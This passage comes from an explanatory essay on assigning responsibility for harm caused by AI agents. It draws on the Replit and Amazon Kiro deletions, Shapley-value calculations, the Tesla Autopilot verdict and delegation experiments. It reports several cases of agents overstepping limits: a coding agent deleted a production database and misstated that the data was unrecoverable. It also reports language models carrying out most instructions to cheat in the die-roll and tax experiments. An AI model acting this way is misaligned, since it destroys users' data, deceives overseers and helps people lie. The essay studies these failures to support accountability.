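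In December, Amazon was developer, deployer and user at once, because it had built Kiro, put it to work and employed the engineers. However Amazon divides the blame among its staff, "user error" is still Amazon's error to a customer who couldn't open Cost Explorer. If the furniture shop had been running Kiro, the same phrase would have meant that the shop should bear the loss. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, as GeekWire points out, so it had a commercial reason to prefer an explanation about access.

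Replit could also have blamed "user error". The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin than most outlets, and pointed to documentation that described the rollback function. Lemkin was also careless to keep trusting the agent with live data when he already doubted its honesty. But he had no way to give it narrower access. In an announcement that PulseAugur carries, Replit said that "until now" its apps had used a single database for both development and live customer data. By Replit's own description, then, no boundary separated the two, although Masad's post makes it sound as if the agent crossed one, saying that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database". When a product offers only broad access, its maker has chosen that access, and blaming the user would have hidden Replit's choice.

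Masad's apology was therefore accurate as well as gracious. It was probably also good business, since Replit's customers may not be programmers and the company can't easily blame them for not knowing better.

### What the companies changed

Replit and Amazon explained their incidents differently, but both responded by restricting access. Within days, Replit began separating development databases from production ones, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the feature was in beta. Replit also improved its rollback system and added Plan Mode, which lets users discuss changes with the agent but prevents the agent from making any.

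Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. However, when a user publishes an app, Replit applies any structural changes made in development to the live database, including deleted columns and tables. A table that the agent deletes in development can therefore still be deleted from production, but only after a person publishes the app. How well this step protects the data depends on how clearly Replit shows the person what will be deleted.

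Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access and other safeguards that it didn't list. The new rule applies to far more people than the engineers involved in December, so someone at Amazon evidently saw a weakness in the system as well as a user's mistake.

### Two more incidents in 2026

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several outages in one week. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, one lasted six hours and kept millions of customers from checking out. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed user error, as it had in December, when an agent acted with a person's access.

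The March explanation is the better of the two because Amazon admitted a fault in the design, adding that "our systems allowed" the error to have a broader impact than it should have. The engineer should perhaps have checked the advice, but responsibility also lies with whoever was in charge of the out-of-date wiki that the tool could read, and with whoever built a shop in which one mistake could spread so far.

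People at Amazon had at first described the problem differently. According to Fortune (2026), a document for an internal meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but the reference was removed before the meeting. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or kept a real pattern off the agenda, and outsiders cannot tell which.

A month later, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, lost three months of client data in nine seconds to an AI agent. Baba Aissa (2026), in *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), reports that Crane held the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus responsible, among others, while many people online blamed Crane. Masad could apologise for both the agent and the database because Replit supplied them, but Crane had combined products from different companies, so no single chief executive could do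 the same.

### An owner for each source

One remedy, like the one proposed for hospitals, is to name the responsible people in advance. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed set of working rules for teams that use AI, requires every AI output to have a named human owner, who accepts accountability for it but need not read all of it. Bara argues that if accountability belongs to a "process", no one has enough incentive to maintain the quality of the checks.

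Naming a single owner for each output is a little crude for an accident like Amazon's, where different people may have assigned the task and granted the access. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) divide ownership by activity for small and medium-sized companies. A business owner answers for the process and its quality, a security owner for permissions, and an IT or security owner for the response to incidents. They also want companies to formally manage changes to prompts, models and tools.

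At AWS, this would mean that the engineer owns the task, a security manager owns the role's permissions and a third person owns any update to Kiro. The criterion also needs an owner, and is the easiest of the four to forget. It should include targets such as the 80% goal, because people who must use an agent every week have a reason to make it convenient.

Koch and Wellbrock also argue that an agent should have its own account rather than work permanently under a human identity. The account should have only the permissions the agent's task requires, and the company should be able to revoke them. With such an account, Kiro would not have gained extra permissions merely because an engineer's role was too broad. A separate account would also make a provenance record far more useful. Koch and Wellbrock cite a survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish people's actions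 from those of agents.

### Fresh approval before irreversible steps

Assigning an owner settles who answers for a deletion but doesn't prevent it. To prevent deletions, Lou and colleagues propose staged control, under which an agent given a task would still need new human authorisation before it extends a plan beyond its original scope, commits resources irreversibly or delegates subtasks to outside tools.

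A coding team could let the agent read the live system but change only a copy. If the agent's plan included a deletion, it would submit the exact command, a list of what the command would affect and a way to undo it. Once a second person approved the command, the system would issue a credential that works only once. If the agent changed the plan, it would need approval again. The control has to be outside the agent, because telling it in a chat to freeze changes doesn't block it from making them.

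People can be wrong about which steps are irreversible. Lemkin's data turned out to be recoverable, although the agent had told him otherwise. Wrongly assuming that data can be recovered is worse, so it seems sensible to treat a deletion as irreversible until somebody has tested the backup.

Bara adds that a team should extend an agent's freedom slowly, after three, five and then eight successful work cycles at successive levels, and that any member should be able to reduce it at once without formal approval. If an error would have severe consequences, a person should review everything before delivery, however good the agent's record is. Under these rules, Lemkin's doubts on the eighth day would have been enough to restrict the agent. He would also have needed a restricted mode, and Replit introduced Plan Mode only afterwards.

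### Reviewers who cannot refuse

All of this relies on reviewers, and a company can use a reviewer mainly as somebody to blame. Employees who must approve an agent's work but lack the means to judge it are, in Koch and Wellbrock's words, "formally responsible but practically powerless". Porter and colleagues warn about such "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A company that uses reviewers this way creates these zones deliberately and presents them as a safeguard.

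If an agent proposes 100 changes a day and a careful check of each takes six minutes, checking them all takes ten hours, so the reviewer will skim. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% didn't trust AI-written code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing. The firm behind the survey sells code-checking software, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

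Staged approval reduces the workload. If only five of the 100 changes delete something or widen the agent's access, checking those five properly takes half an hour. But somebody has to sort the changes correctly, and several edits that each look harmless can do serious damage together.

Koch and Wellbrock say that besides time, reviewers need criteria, evidence, training and the authority to reject the work. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reported that after the March outages Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, and criticized the company for wanting more oversight from fewer people. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. If a company adopted such a rule, senior engineers would need to know that managers would support them if they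 delayed a release.

A company can test whether its reviewers have any real power. Koch and Wellbrock suggest tracking how often people override the agent, though a very low rate could mean either that the agent is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking. Bara suggests planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, which would help to tell these apart. Bara expects teams under pressure to drop such tests early, and accepts that companies which always put delivery first will get round the rules. Neither framework has had a field trial, so we don't know how well they work under deadline pressure. When a reviewer approves a disastrous deletion after a glance, the finance director or anyone else investigating should find out how many other approvals were due that day and who set that number.

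## Calculating how much each source contributed

An investigator who has found the owners of the instruction, the target and the update still has to decide how much each contributed to the damage. With enough measurements she can calculate this, but there are several methods and they give different answers, mostly because there is no natural way to divide harm caused by a combination of faults.

### A worked example

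Suppose a retailer much bigger than the furniture shop runs the same kind of refund agent, with similar faults. A team lead wrote a vague directive (D), an operations manager chose a poor optimisation criterion (O), and another company shipped a risky adaptive update (U). Suppose also that the retailer has measured how often the agent pays a refund it shouldn't under every combination of these faults. All the figures are imaginary.

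| Faults present | Incidents per 10,000 tasks | Extra incidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 |
| O | 3 | 2 |
| U | 2 | 1 |
| D and O | 8 | 7 |
| D and U | 4 | 3 |
| O and U | 10 | 9 |
| D, O and U | 40 | 39 |

Acting separately, the three sources add only 4 of the 39 extra incidents. The vague instruction adds one, as the team lead points out, the manager's target adds two, and the update adds one. Each owner can fairly call that separate contribution small.

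The critics instead start with every fault present and consider removing one at a time. A clear instruction would have cut the incidents from 40 to 10, preventing 30. A better criterion would have prevented 36, and skipping the update would have prevented 32. So each critic can truthfully call the fault they consider decisive. The three reductions add up to 98, two and a half times the number of extra incidents.

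The results differ widely because the faults make each other worse, not because anyone made a mistake. Single faults cause 4 of the extra incidents, and pairs of faults cause another 11 (4 from D and O, 1 from D and U, 6 from O and U). The remaining 24 happen only when all three faults are present. The owners leave out those 24, while the critics together count each one three times.

### Averaging over every order

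The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint total in 1953. Imagine adding the faults one at a time and charging each with the increase it brings when it arrives. The increase depends on which faults are already there, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. The *Shapley value* of a fault i is

φ(i) = the average, over all orders, of v(S and i) − v(S)

where S is the set of faults already present when i arrives, and v is the number of extra incidents. Three faults can arrive in six orders.

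| Order of arrival | D adds | O adds | U adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, O, U | 1 | 6 | 32 |
| D, U, O | 1 | 36 | 2 |
| O, D, U | 5 | 2 | 32 |
| O, U, D | 30 | 2 | 7 |
| U, D, O | 2 | 36 | 1 |
| U, O, D | 30 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 69 | 90 | 75 |
| Average | 11.5 | 15 | 12.5 |

The averages add up to exactly 39, so the method accounts for all the extra harm without counting any of it twice. It attributes 29% of that harm to the vague directive, 38% to the criterion and 32% to the update.

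Giving every order equal weight splits each joint effect equally among the contributors that produce it. The instruction's 11.5 incidents consist of the 1 it causes alone, half of the 4 it causes with the target, half of the 1 it causes with the update, and a third of the 24 that all three cause together. An equal split is a reasonable default when there is no reason to treat the contributors differently, but contributors will usually claim there is one. The model company, for example, would object to using the actual order of events, because if the instruction came first, then the target, then the update, the update would be assigned 32 of the 39 incidents.

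The shares also depend on how finely the investigator divides the contributors. Suppose the update reached the agent only because the model company released it and the retailer's IT staff had left automatic upgrades on. If the investigator treats these as two contributors, the team lead's share falls to 9.3 and the manager's to 12, while the company and the IT staff get 8.8 each. With the same incidents, the update's total rises from 12.5 to 17.7.

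Filling in the table can also take a lot of testing. Three faults make eight combinations, but ten would make 1,024. Telling a rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate of 2 in 10,000, by the usual statistical standards, takes about 235,000 test tasks for each combination. OpenAI's figures on the Hugging Face break-in cover only a few combinations, so they aren't enough to calculate shares like these.

### How close a factor came to being decisive

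Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, take a different approach. A factor's *degree of responsibility* is

1/(1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the factor became decisive, in the sense of a but-for cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each supporter's degree is 1/6.

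A simpler rule allows a comparison with the Shapley value. In this example, harm happens if the directive (D) is present along with the criterion (O) or the update (U), and all three are present. Fixing the directive alone would prevent the harm, so its degree is 1. Fixing the criterion would prevent the harm only if the update were removed first, so the criterion's degree is 1/2, and the same reasoning gives the update 1/2. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the directive and 1/6 for each of the others, because the directive completes the harmful combination in four of the six possible orders and each of the others completes it in one.

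The degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole. This makes them less useful to an insurer who has to divide a bill, but more useful when many people contributed to a harm. If ten people each made a mistake and the harm needed all ten, the Shapley value gives each of them a tenth, which seems to excuse them. The degree of responsibility is 1 for each person, because any of them could have prevented the harm.

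The degree can also miss differences between contributors, since it counts only the smallest set of changes. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example that applies to the retailer. Suppose preventing an incident required the team lead and either the manager or the model company to act differently. All three then get 1/2, because each belongs to a pair that could have prevented it, even though the team lead belongs to both pairs. Calculating the degree also requires a yes-or-no outcome and a known rule connecting the faults to it, but most companies have at best rough frequencies.

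### Why a share of the cause is not a share of the blame

None of these numbers depends on what anybody knew. Chockler and Halpern separately define the *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what they knew at the time. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

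In each of the retailer's 24 incidents that needed all three faults, fixing any one fault would have prevented the incident, so each has degree of responsibility 1. But if the team lead knew nothing about the target or the update, and would have put the chance that both were faulty at 5%, her degree of blame is 0.05. If the manager had read her instruction and the developer's release notes, and would have put the chance that both were faulty at 50%, his degree of blame is 0.5.

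This could reward people for not finding out what might happen. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid that by asking what a reasonably informed person in that role should have foreseen. That seems right, but the calculation then includes a judgement about what the role demands.

Duty matters at least as much as knowledge. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for auditing groups of AI agents, robots and people. When the researchers changed only the standard of duty and kept the causal facts the same, the verdict on who was culpable flipped in 69.8% of cases. They also simulated 600 attacks in which a malicious participant made an innocent one a real cause of harm by following a policy such as "if that message arrives, do the damage; otherwise behave". The victim's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time, but the system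 never found the victim culpable, because the victim had broken no rule. Assigning blame from the causal figures alone would have meant blaming an innocent participant in all 600 attacks.

The calculation also leaves out how hard each fault would have been to prevent. The team lead has the smallest Shapley value, 11.5, but she could have prevented 30 incidents by spending ten minutes rewriting her instruction. Withholding the update would have prevented 32, but might have kept security fixes from thousands of other customers. American negligence law often weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it would be expected to prevent, and by that test she looks worse than her Shapley value suggests. A cap on total refunds might have limited the losses more easily than fixing any of the faults, but the table has no column for a cap, so it leaves out the person who failed to set one.

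### Choosing the baseline

Every figure so far compares the agent with an ideal one that had a clear instruction, a good target and no risky update. The retailer might prefer to compare it with the previous model version. The day before the update, when the vague instruction and poor target were already in place, there were 8 incidents per 10,000 tasks, and the next day there were 40. On that baseline, the update caused all 32 additional incidents and the retailer's staff caused none. The model company would rather start from a customer with a clear instruction and a good target, for whom the update added one incident.

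A subtler move is to treat one of the faults as normal. The manager could say that every support centre has a speed target, so the calculation should take it as given. That leaves 37 extra incidents to divide, with Shapley values of 17.5 for the directive and 19.5 for the update. The criterion, which previously had the largest share, no longer has one.

This is close to how people usually talk about causes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, notes that judgements about what is normal or typical are well known to affect what people count as a cause, and refines the formal definition to allow for them. A fire investigator, for example, blames the match and ignores the oxygen. But the retailer and the developer disagree about whether a vague prompt is more like the match or the oxygen.

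So the choice of baseline needs a reason. If the developer promised stable behaviour, the previous version is a fair comparison. If, under the contract, the developer could make changes without notice and customers were supposed to test each one, the retailer's reliance on the old version is a weaker reason to use it as the baseline. The previous version may also have been unsafe in some other way, which would have ruled out keeping it.

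### How a jury divided responsibility

Juries divide responsibility without such tables. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% in Benavides v. Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

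The jury set compensation at $35 million for Benavides Leon's mother, $24 million for her father and $70 million for Angulo, according to Newstalk ZB. The sum runs as follows:

total compensation: 35 + 24 + 70 = $129 million

Tesla's share: 33% of 129 = $42.6 million

punitive damages against Tesla: $200 million

Tesla's total: $242.6 million

The jury assigned McGee 67% of the responsibility, which comes to $86.4 million, but Reuters (2025) reported that he was not a defendant and would not pay it. He had settled separately, according to Fortune (2025). Under joint liability, Tesla might have owed the whole $129 million.

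Both sides made arguments like those of the retailer's critics. The plaintiffs said the car didn't restrict where drivers could use Autopilot, had no camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and didn't brake automatically for hazards outside the lane. Tesla argued in its motion to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025) that McGee was the sole cause. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla, adds that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that the plaintiffs identified no car from 2019 that would have prevented the crash.

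Suppose the jurors thought that either an attentive driver or a better-designed car would have prevented the crash. Both the driver and the car's design were then but-for causes, so each would have a Shapley value of 50% and a degree of responsibility of 1. The jury's split of 67% and 33% matches neither measure, so the jurors presumably also weighed how badly each party had behaved. That is sensible, but nobody can check whether 33% should have been 25%. In 2022 another federal jury in Florida assigned just 1% to Tesla, after an 18-year-old took a 25 mph curve at 116 mph in a car whose speed limiter had been deactivated (PropertyCasualty360 (2022)). The facts were very different, so the difference between the verdicts doesn't show that juries are arbitrary.

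The $200 million is a punishment for Tesla's conduct, so it doesn't have to match Tesla's share of the cause. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury punished Tesla after finding the driver primarily responsible, and denies that Tesla did anything reprehensible. Tesla's percentage may still affect the size of the punitive award. Tesla says that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation awarded against it, which would limit them to about $128 million and reduce its total to about $170 million. The punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's own share of the compensation, but only 1.6 times the full $129 million. Choosing which of these amounts to use for the cap is another baseline problem, and it could change the punitive award by about $72 million.

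In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla, which had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer, appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the three-times limit, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

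### Auditing an incident automatically

Du and Chen's system, published in August 2026, is meant to replace the jury's impression with a repeatable calculation. Every participant, human or machine, signs each message it sends and cites the messages it is acting on. The system stores these messages in a record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. After an accident, it discards commands that never took effect, searches the rest for the smallest set of causes, and re-runs the incident without those causes to check that the harm no longer occurs. It then assigns each participant a degree of responsibility and separately lists whether they had a duty and breached it. Du and Chen offer the result as evidence for courts and insurers and say that it does not apportion legal liability.

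Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language models solving maths problems, in which several solvers passed answers to an aggregator that had a duty to combine them properly. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes, so a method that names only one culprit would have been wrong about nearly all of them. On a scale where 0 is perfect, Audita's error was 0.159, against 0.589 for a language model asked to pick the culprit. When given accidents that were nobody's fault, the language models asked to assign blame named somebody every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Audita assigned no blame in 300 such accidents.

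A method based on Shapley values scored 0.223, but this comparison is less informative than it looks because Du and Chen defined the correct answers using degrees of responsibility and duties, which Audita also calculates. A method that divides harm into shares was bound to differ. On the smallest model they tested, the Shapley method was closer to their answers. All the evidence comes from simulations and test problems, although Du and Chen based their accident scenarios on public records of robot accidents.

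The guarantees depend on three assumptions, and the retailer would have trouble meeting at least two of them. The first is that an auditor can re-run every component exactly. The retailer's agent runs on another company's servers, where the same input may not give the same output, so an auditor could offer only statistical evidence. If the developer has retired the old version, the auditor may be unable to compare it with the new one.

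Audita also assumes that people and agents influence each other only through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination outside that channel, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible. A manager who mentions a target in a meeting would have the same effect. The remaining assumption, that nobody steals a participant's signing key, is easier to meet with ordinary security.

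Even a perfect record of messages would cover instructions much better than built-in objectives or updates, because a reward that shaped the model during training is not a message. Audita can report that the agent broke a rule, but someone else has to work out whether its training, its target or a recent update caused this. Audita also needs a specific moment at which something went wrong, which excludes harm that builds up gradually, such as from a chatbot's flattery over several months.

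### What a provenance record has to contain

Hu and colleagues, writing in May 2026, start from the organisations behind the components. They want each system to come with a list of who built, deployed or maintains each component, a map of how the components depend on one another, a record of every step the agent took, and evidence of what each party knew or should have known beforehand. Before a new component goes live, they want someone to test how it changes the parties' contributions. A retailer that did this would have tried the update with its real instruction and target and seen incidents jump from 8 to 40.

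They define a party's causal contribution as

κ = P(harm) − P(harm without that party's decisions)

In the worked example, this gives the critics' figures of 30, 36 and 32 per 10,000. A party's responsibility is proportional to κ if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remainder goes to an "institutional layer" of bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation but failed to.

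The formula doesn't determine how big that remainder is. Suppose the model company could not have foreseen the harm. Its third of the total might go to the institutional layer, or to the team lead and the manager, raising their shares to 45% and 55%. Both results satisfy the definition, but the team lead would answer for under a third of the harm in the first case and nearly half in the second.

The paper's experiments address a different problem, which is predicting failure. Hu and colleagues trained monitors to read the first part of an agent's run and predict whether it would fail, and on four benchmarks the monitors did much better than chance. In one web-browsing test, for instance, repeated clicking without any typing was a warning sign. Such signs could help a company stop a run in time, but they may not be what causes the failure. Hu and colleagues later hold a tool's developer responsible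 for a misdirected search, but that is their own judgement and not a result from the monitor.

To fill in a table like the retailer's, a provenance record would also need to include the target behind each task and a working copy of each model version. The retailer can record the targets itself, but only the model company can keep the old models running.

### The Accountability Horizon

Better records might not be enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, published in April, present a theorem according to which some groups of people and AI agents cannot have any legitimate division of responsibility, whatever their records. They require a division to meet four conditions:

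- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome bear responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they themselves did.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant has more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent, such as a team lead who corrects an agent that then adapts to her corrections. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions: how much of what it does falls outside human approval, and how much of what it believes its supervisor can't infer. Call the lowest such product in the loop Λ. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee the loop's joint outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. With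 n members in the smallest loop, the shares can therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever

Λ > 1 − 1/n

For one person and one agent, the threshold is 0.5. If 80% of the agent's actions fall outside approval and its supervisor can't infer 80% of its beliefs, Λ is 0.64. The person and the agent can then each bear at most 36% of the responsibility, which leaves 28% assigned to neither. An audit committee helps only if it makes the agent less autonomous.

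The proof also assumes that each agent's behaviour blends a policy that follows people's wishes with an independent one, though Tibebu and Shemtaga offer a version that relaxes this. Feedback must die down so that the group settles into a single equilibrium. Anyone who can foresee an outcome must have some effect on it, and vice versa. The pattern of who influences whom must stay fixed during the period under study.

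Real organisations often break these assumptions. Role fluidity changes who influences whom, sometimes within a week. OpenAI's agents egged each other on through their message board, so the feedback between them doesn't seem to have died down. A developer can affect an outcome it couldn't have foreseen, and an auditor can foresee one without affecting it. The model also covers only individual people and AI agents, and only those inside the loop can answer for the outcome. The manager who set the speed target and the company that trained the AI may both be outside the loop, yet managers and companies like these were the best candidates for blame in most of the incidents described so far.

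The paper's own examples don't show a real organisation above the threshold either. Its hospital scores 0.175 and its trading firm 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.667, and its government office has no mixed loop. The trading firm exceeds the threshold only after Tibebu and Shemtaga increase its agents' autonomy. They also ran 3,000 randomly generated groups through the model, but they say this checks only that the model is internally consistent.

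The foreseeability condition is a bigger problem than any of this. Suppose a drunk driver, alone in an ordinary car, knows there is a one in a thousand chance of killing someone and then does. Under that condition, the driver can bear at most a thousandth of the responsibility, so completeness fails even without AI or a feedback loop. The retailer's incidents happen in at most 0.4% of tasks, so its three contributors together could bear at most 1.2% of the responsibility for any one incident, even if the agent had no autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a legitimate division always exists below their threshold, but their proof assumes that the participants' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, which isn't true for rare accidents.

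The condition is also too easy for large groups to meet. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two but 0.9 for a loop of ten, because each extra member adds a little more foresight to the total. Ten people who each saw a 10% chance of disaster could together carry full responsibility for it, even if all ten had read the same memo. A company could therefore get back under the threshold by adding reviewers to the loop, although people who have studied the problem of many hands would expect that to make matters worse.

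## Experiments on delegating to AI and on blaming human-AI teams

The retailer's calculation took the vague instruction and the poor target as given. Psychologists have studied how the method of delegating a task affects what people ask for in the first place. They have also studied how observers divide the blame when a person and an AI system get something wrong together.

### Three ways to tell a machine what to report

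Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of honesty. Participants all saw the same ten die rolls and reported each one, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on up to six cents. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

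In the first study, 597 people in the United States either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. Some wrote rules stating which number the program should report for each roll. Others trained it on a set of past reports, choosing one that was honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. The rest gave it a goal by setting a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

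| Who reported, and on what instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| The program, following explicit rules | about 75% |
| The program, learning from example data | about 50% |
| The program, pursuing a goal | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever method they were offered, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

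The 15% figure probably overstates the dishonesty a little. Köbis and colleagues counted participants as honest only if they set the dial all the way to accuracy, so anyone who set it one notch away counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead. A bigger reservation is that at most 25 cents was at stake and the lie had no obvious victim.

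### Wanting the result without asking for the act

To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to write something like "if the roll is 1, report 6", which is an instruction to lie. A participant who turns the dial to profit doesn't mention any particular roll, and the program determines which numbers to change. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats or be seen that way by others. Setting a goal makes it easier to cheat without feeling or looking like a cheat, because the person never has to describe the dishonest act.

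In this experiment, participants instructed the program by using a dial to choose what it should optimise. This gave them very little excuse, since false reports were the only way to raise the profit and the researchers had shown them how the program worked. They knew enough to be blamed, and the dial only let them avoid asking for false reports in words.

Targets at work are usually more ambiguous. The operations manager at the furniture shop could reply that there are honest ways to close tickets faster, such as writing shorter emails. An investigator can therefore ask whether anyone could have reached the target honestly. If nobody could, setting it was much the same as ordering the cheating. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental-pricing algorithm that engaged in unlawful price fixing, which its sellers marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price".

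Delegating can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group must contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. It also describes an older experiment in which people chose a human agent to share out money for them and tended to pick the agents who gave away the least.

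### Whether the agent obeys

People mostly instruct language models in ordinary sentences, so Köbis and colleagues asked 390 participants to write instructions for a model and for a human agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the machine than from the human agent. In a later test about declaring income for tax, the difference was small: people intended the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent 85.0%.

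The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, even though the researchers paid them to do what the writer wanted. In the die-roll test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. These rates fell to around 60% in the tax test, where the tax went to the Red Cross. Of the 390 participants, 55 asked the machine for full cheating in the die-roll test. At the human and die-roll rates above, human agents would have carried out 14 to 22 of those requests, and GPT-4o about 54.

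Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The tests of safeguards may be more informative. Reminding the models that dishonesty violates "fairness and integrity" worked on GPT-4, but the three newer models still mostly followed instructions to cheat. In the die-roll test, all four mostly refused only when the researchers ended the user's message with an explicit ban on misreporting rolls. A company can't write such a ban for every task in advance, and a user who wants to cheat won't add one.

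A human agent who receives a dishonest instruction also has control over the outcome. The agent may prevent the harm by refusing, and shares the blame if they obey. When a model complies instead, the blame falls on the person who gave the instruction, and perhaps on whoever supplied a model that would follow it. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may have the advantage of leaving more evidence. A log of the dial setting would make it harder for the participant to claim innocence.

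### Blame in a team of two

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied how observers divide responsibility when they don't know which teammate made the mistake. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a bank employee who assesses loan applications with a partner. An audit finds the team responsible for an error, such as discriminating against clients or lending them more than they could repay. The partner was a colleague for some participants and an AI system for others, with everything else kept the same. Participants divided responsibility between the two teammates on a slider from 0 to 100.

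| Whom the participant judged | Share for a human paired with an AI | Share for a human paired with a human | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: themselves | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| Study 2: an employee, serious harm | about 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| Study 2: an employee, minor harm | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| Study 3: themselves | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| Study 4: another person | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| Study 4: themselves | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

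The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect therefore ranged from small to fairly large, and it appeared in every comparison, including the one involving a filing error that only made another team work late.

Participants accepted more blame when paired with an AI than with a human colleague, which is surprising because people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. In the first study, they still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI, but they put even more on a human colleague.

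Participants also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. In the serious-harm story, answers about two humans clustered near an even split, with a standard deviation of 11. For a human and an AI, the standard deviation was 23, so some participants must have blamed the machine heavily while others hardly blamed it at all.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy, meaning how free each teammate seems to decide what to do. People see an AI system as working within limits set by others, so they look to the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden the result. In the second study, participants also used a slider to divide autonomy between the teammates. They gave the human about 70 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with a colleague. This difference statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which responsibility shifted.

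That leaves more than half of the shift unexplained. The researchers also measured autonomy without varying it, and asked about it after participants had assigned responsibility, so some people may have called the human freer to justify blame they had already given. Still, two rival explanations did worse. Participants paired with an AI didn't feel a greater threat to their self-worth, and how much of a mind they saw in their teammate didn't explain the result.

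Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as correct because participants had no reason to suspect either teammate, but this is doubtful. On the standard philosophical view, an AI system can't be morally responsible, so people should bear all the blame, though not necessarily this employee. The slider gave participants no way to blame the manager who set up the team or the company that supplied the AI, so those who thought the machine wasn't to blame could only move it towards the employee.

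### Adding the developer

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants to rate each contributor on a separate scale, so participants could blame one without excusing another. In their story, an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user. The researchers varied how much the AI decided for itself. Some versions added a developer, and one described the AI's language model separately from the tool that carries out its actions. Each version had about 50 to 80 participants.

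| What happened in the story | Blame for user | Blame for AI | Blame for developer |
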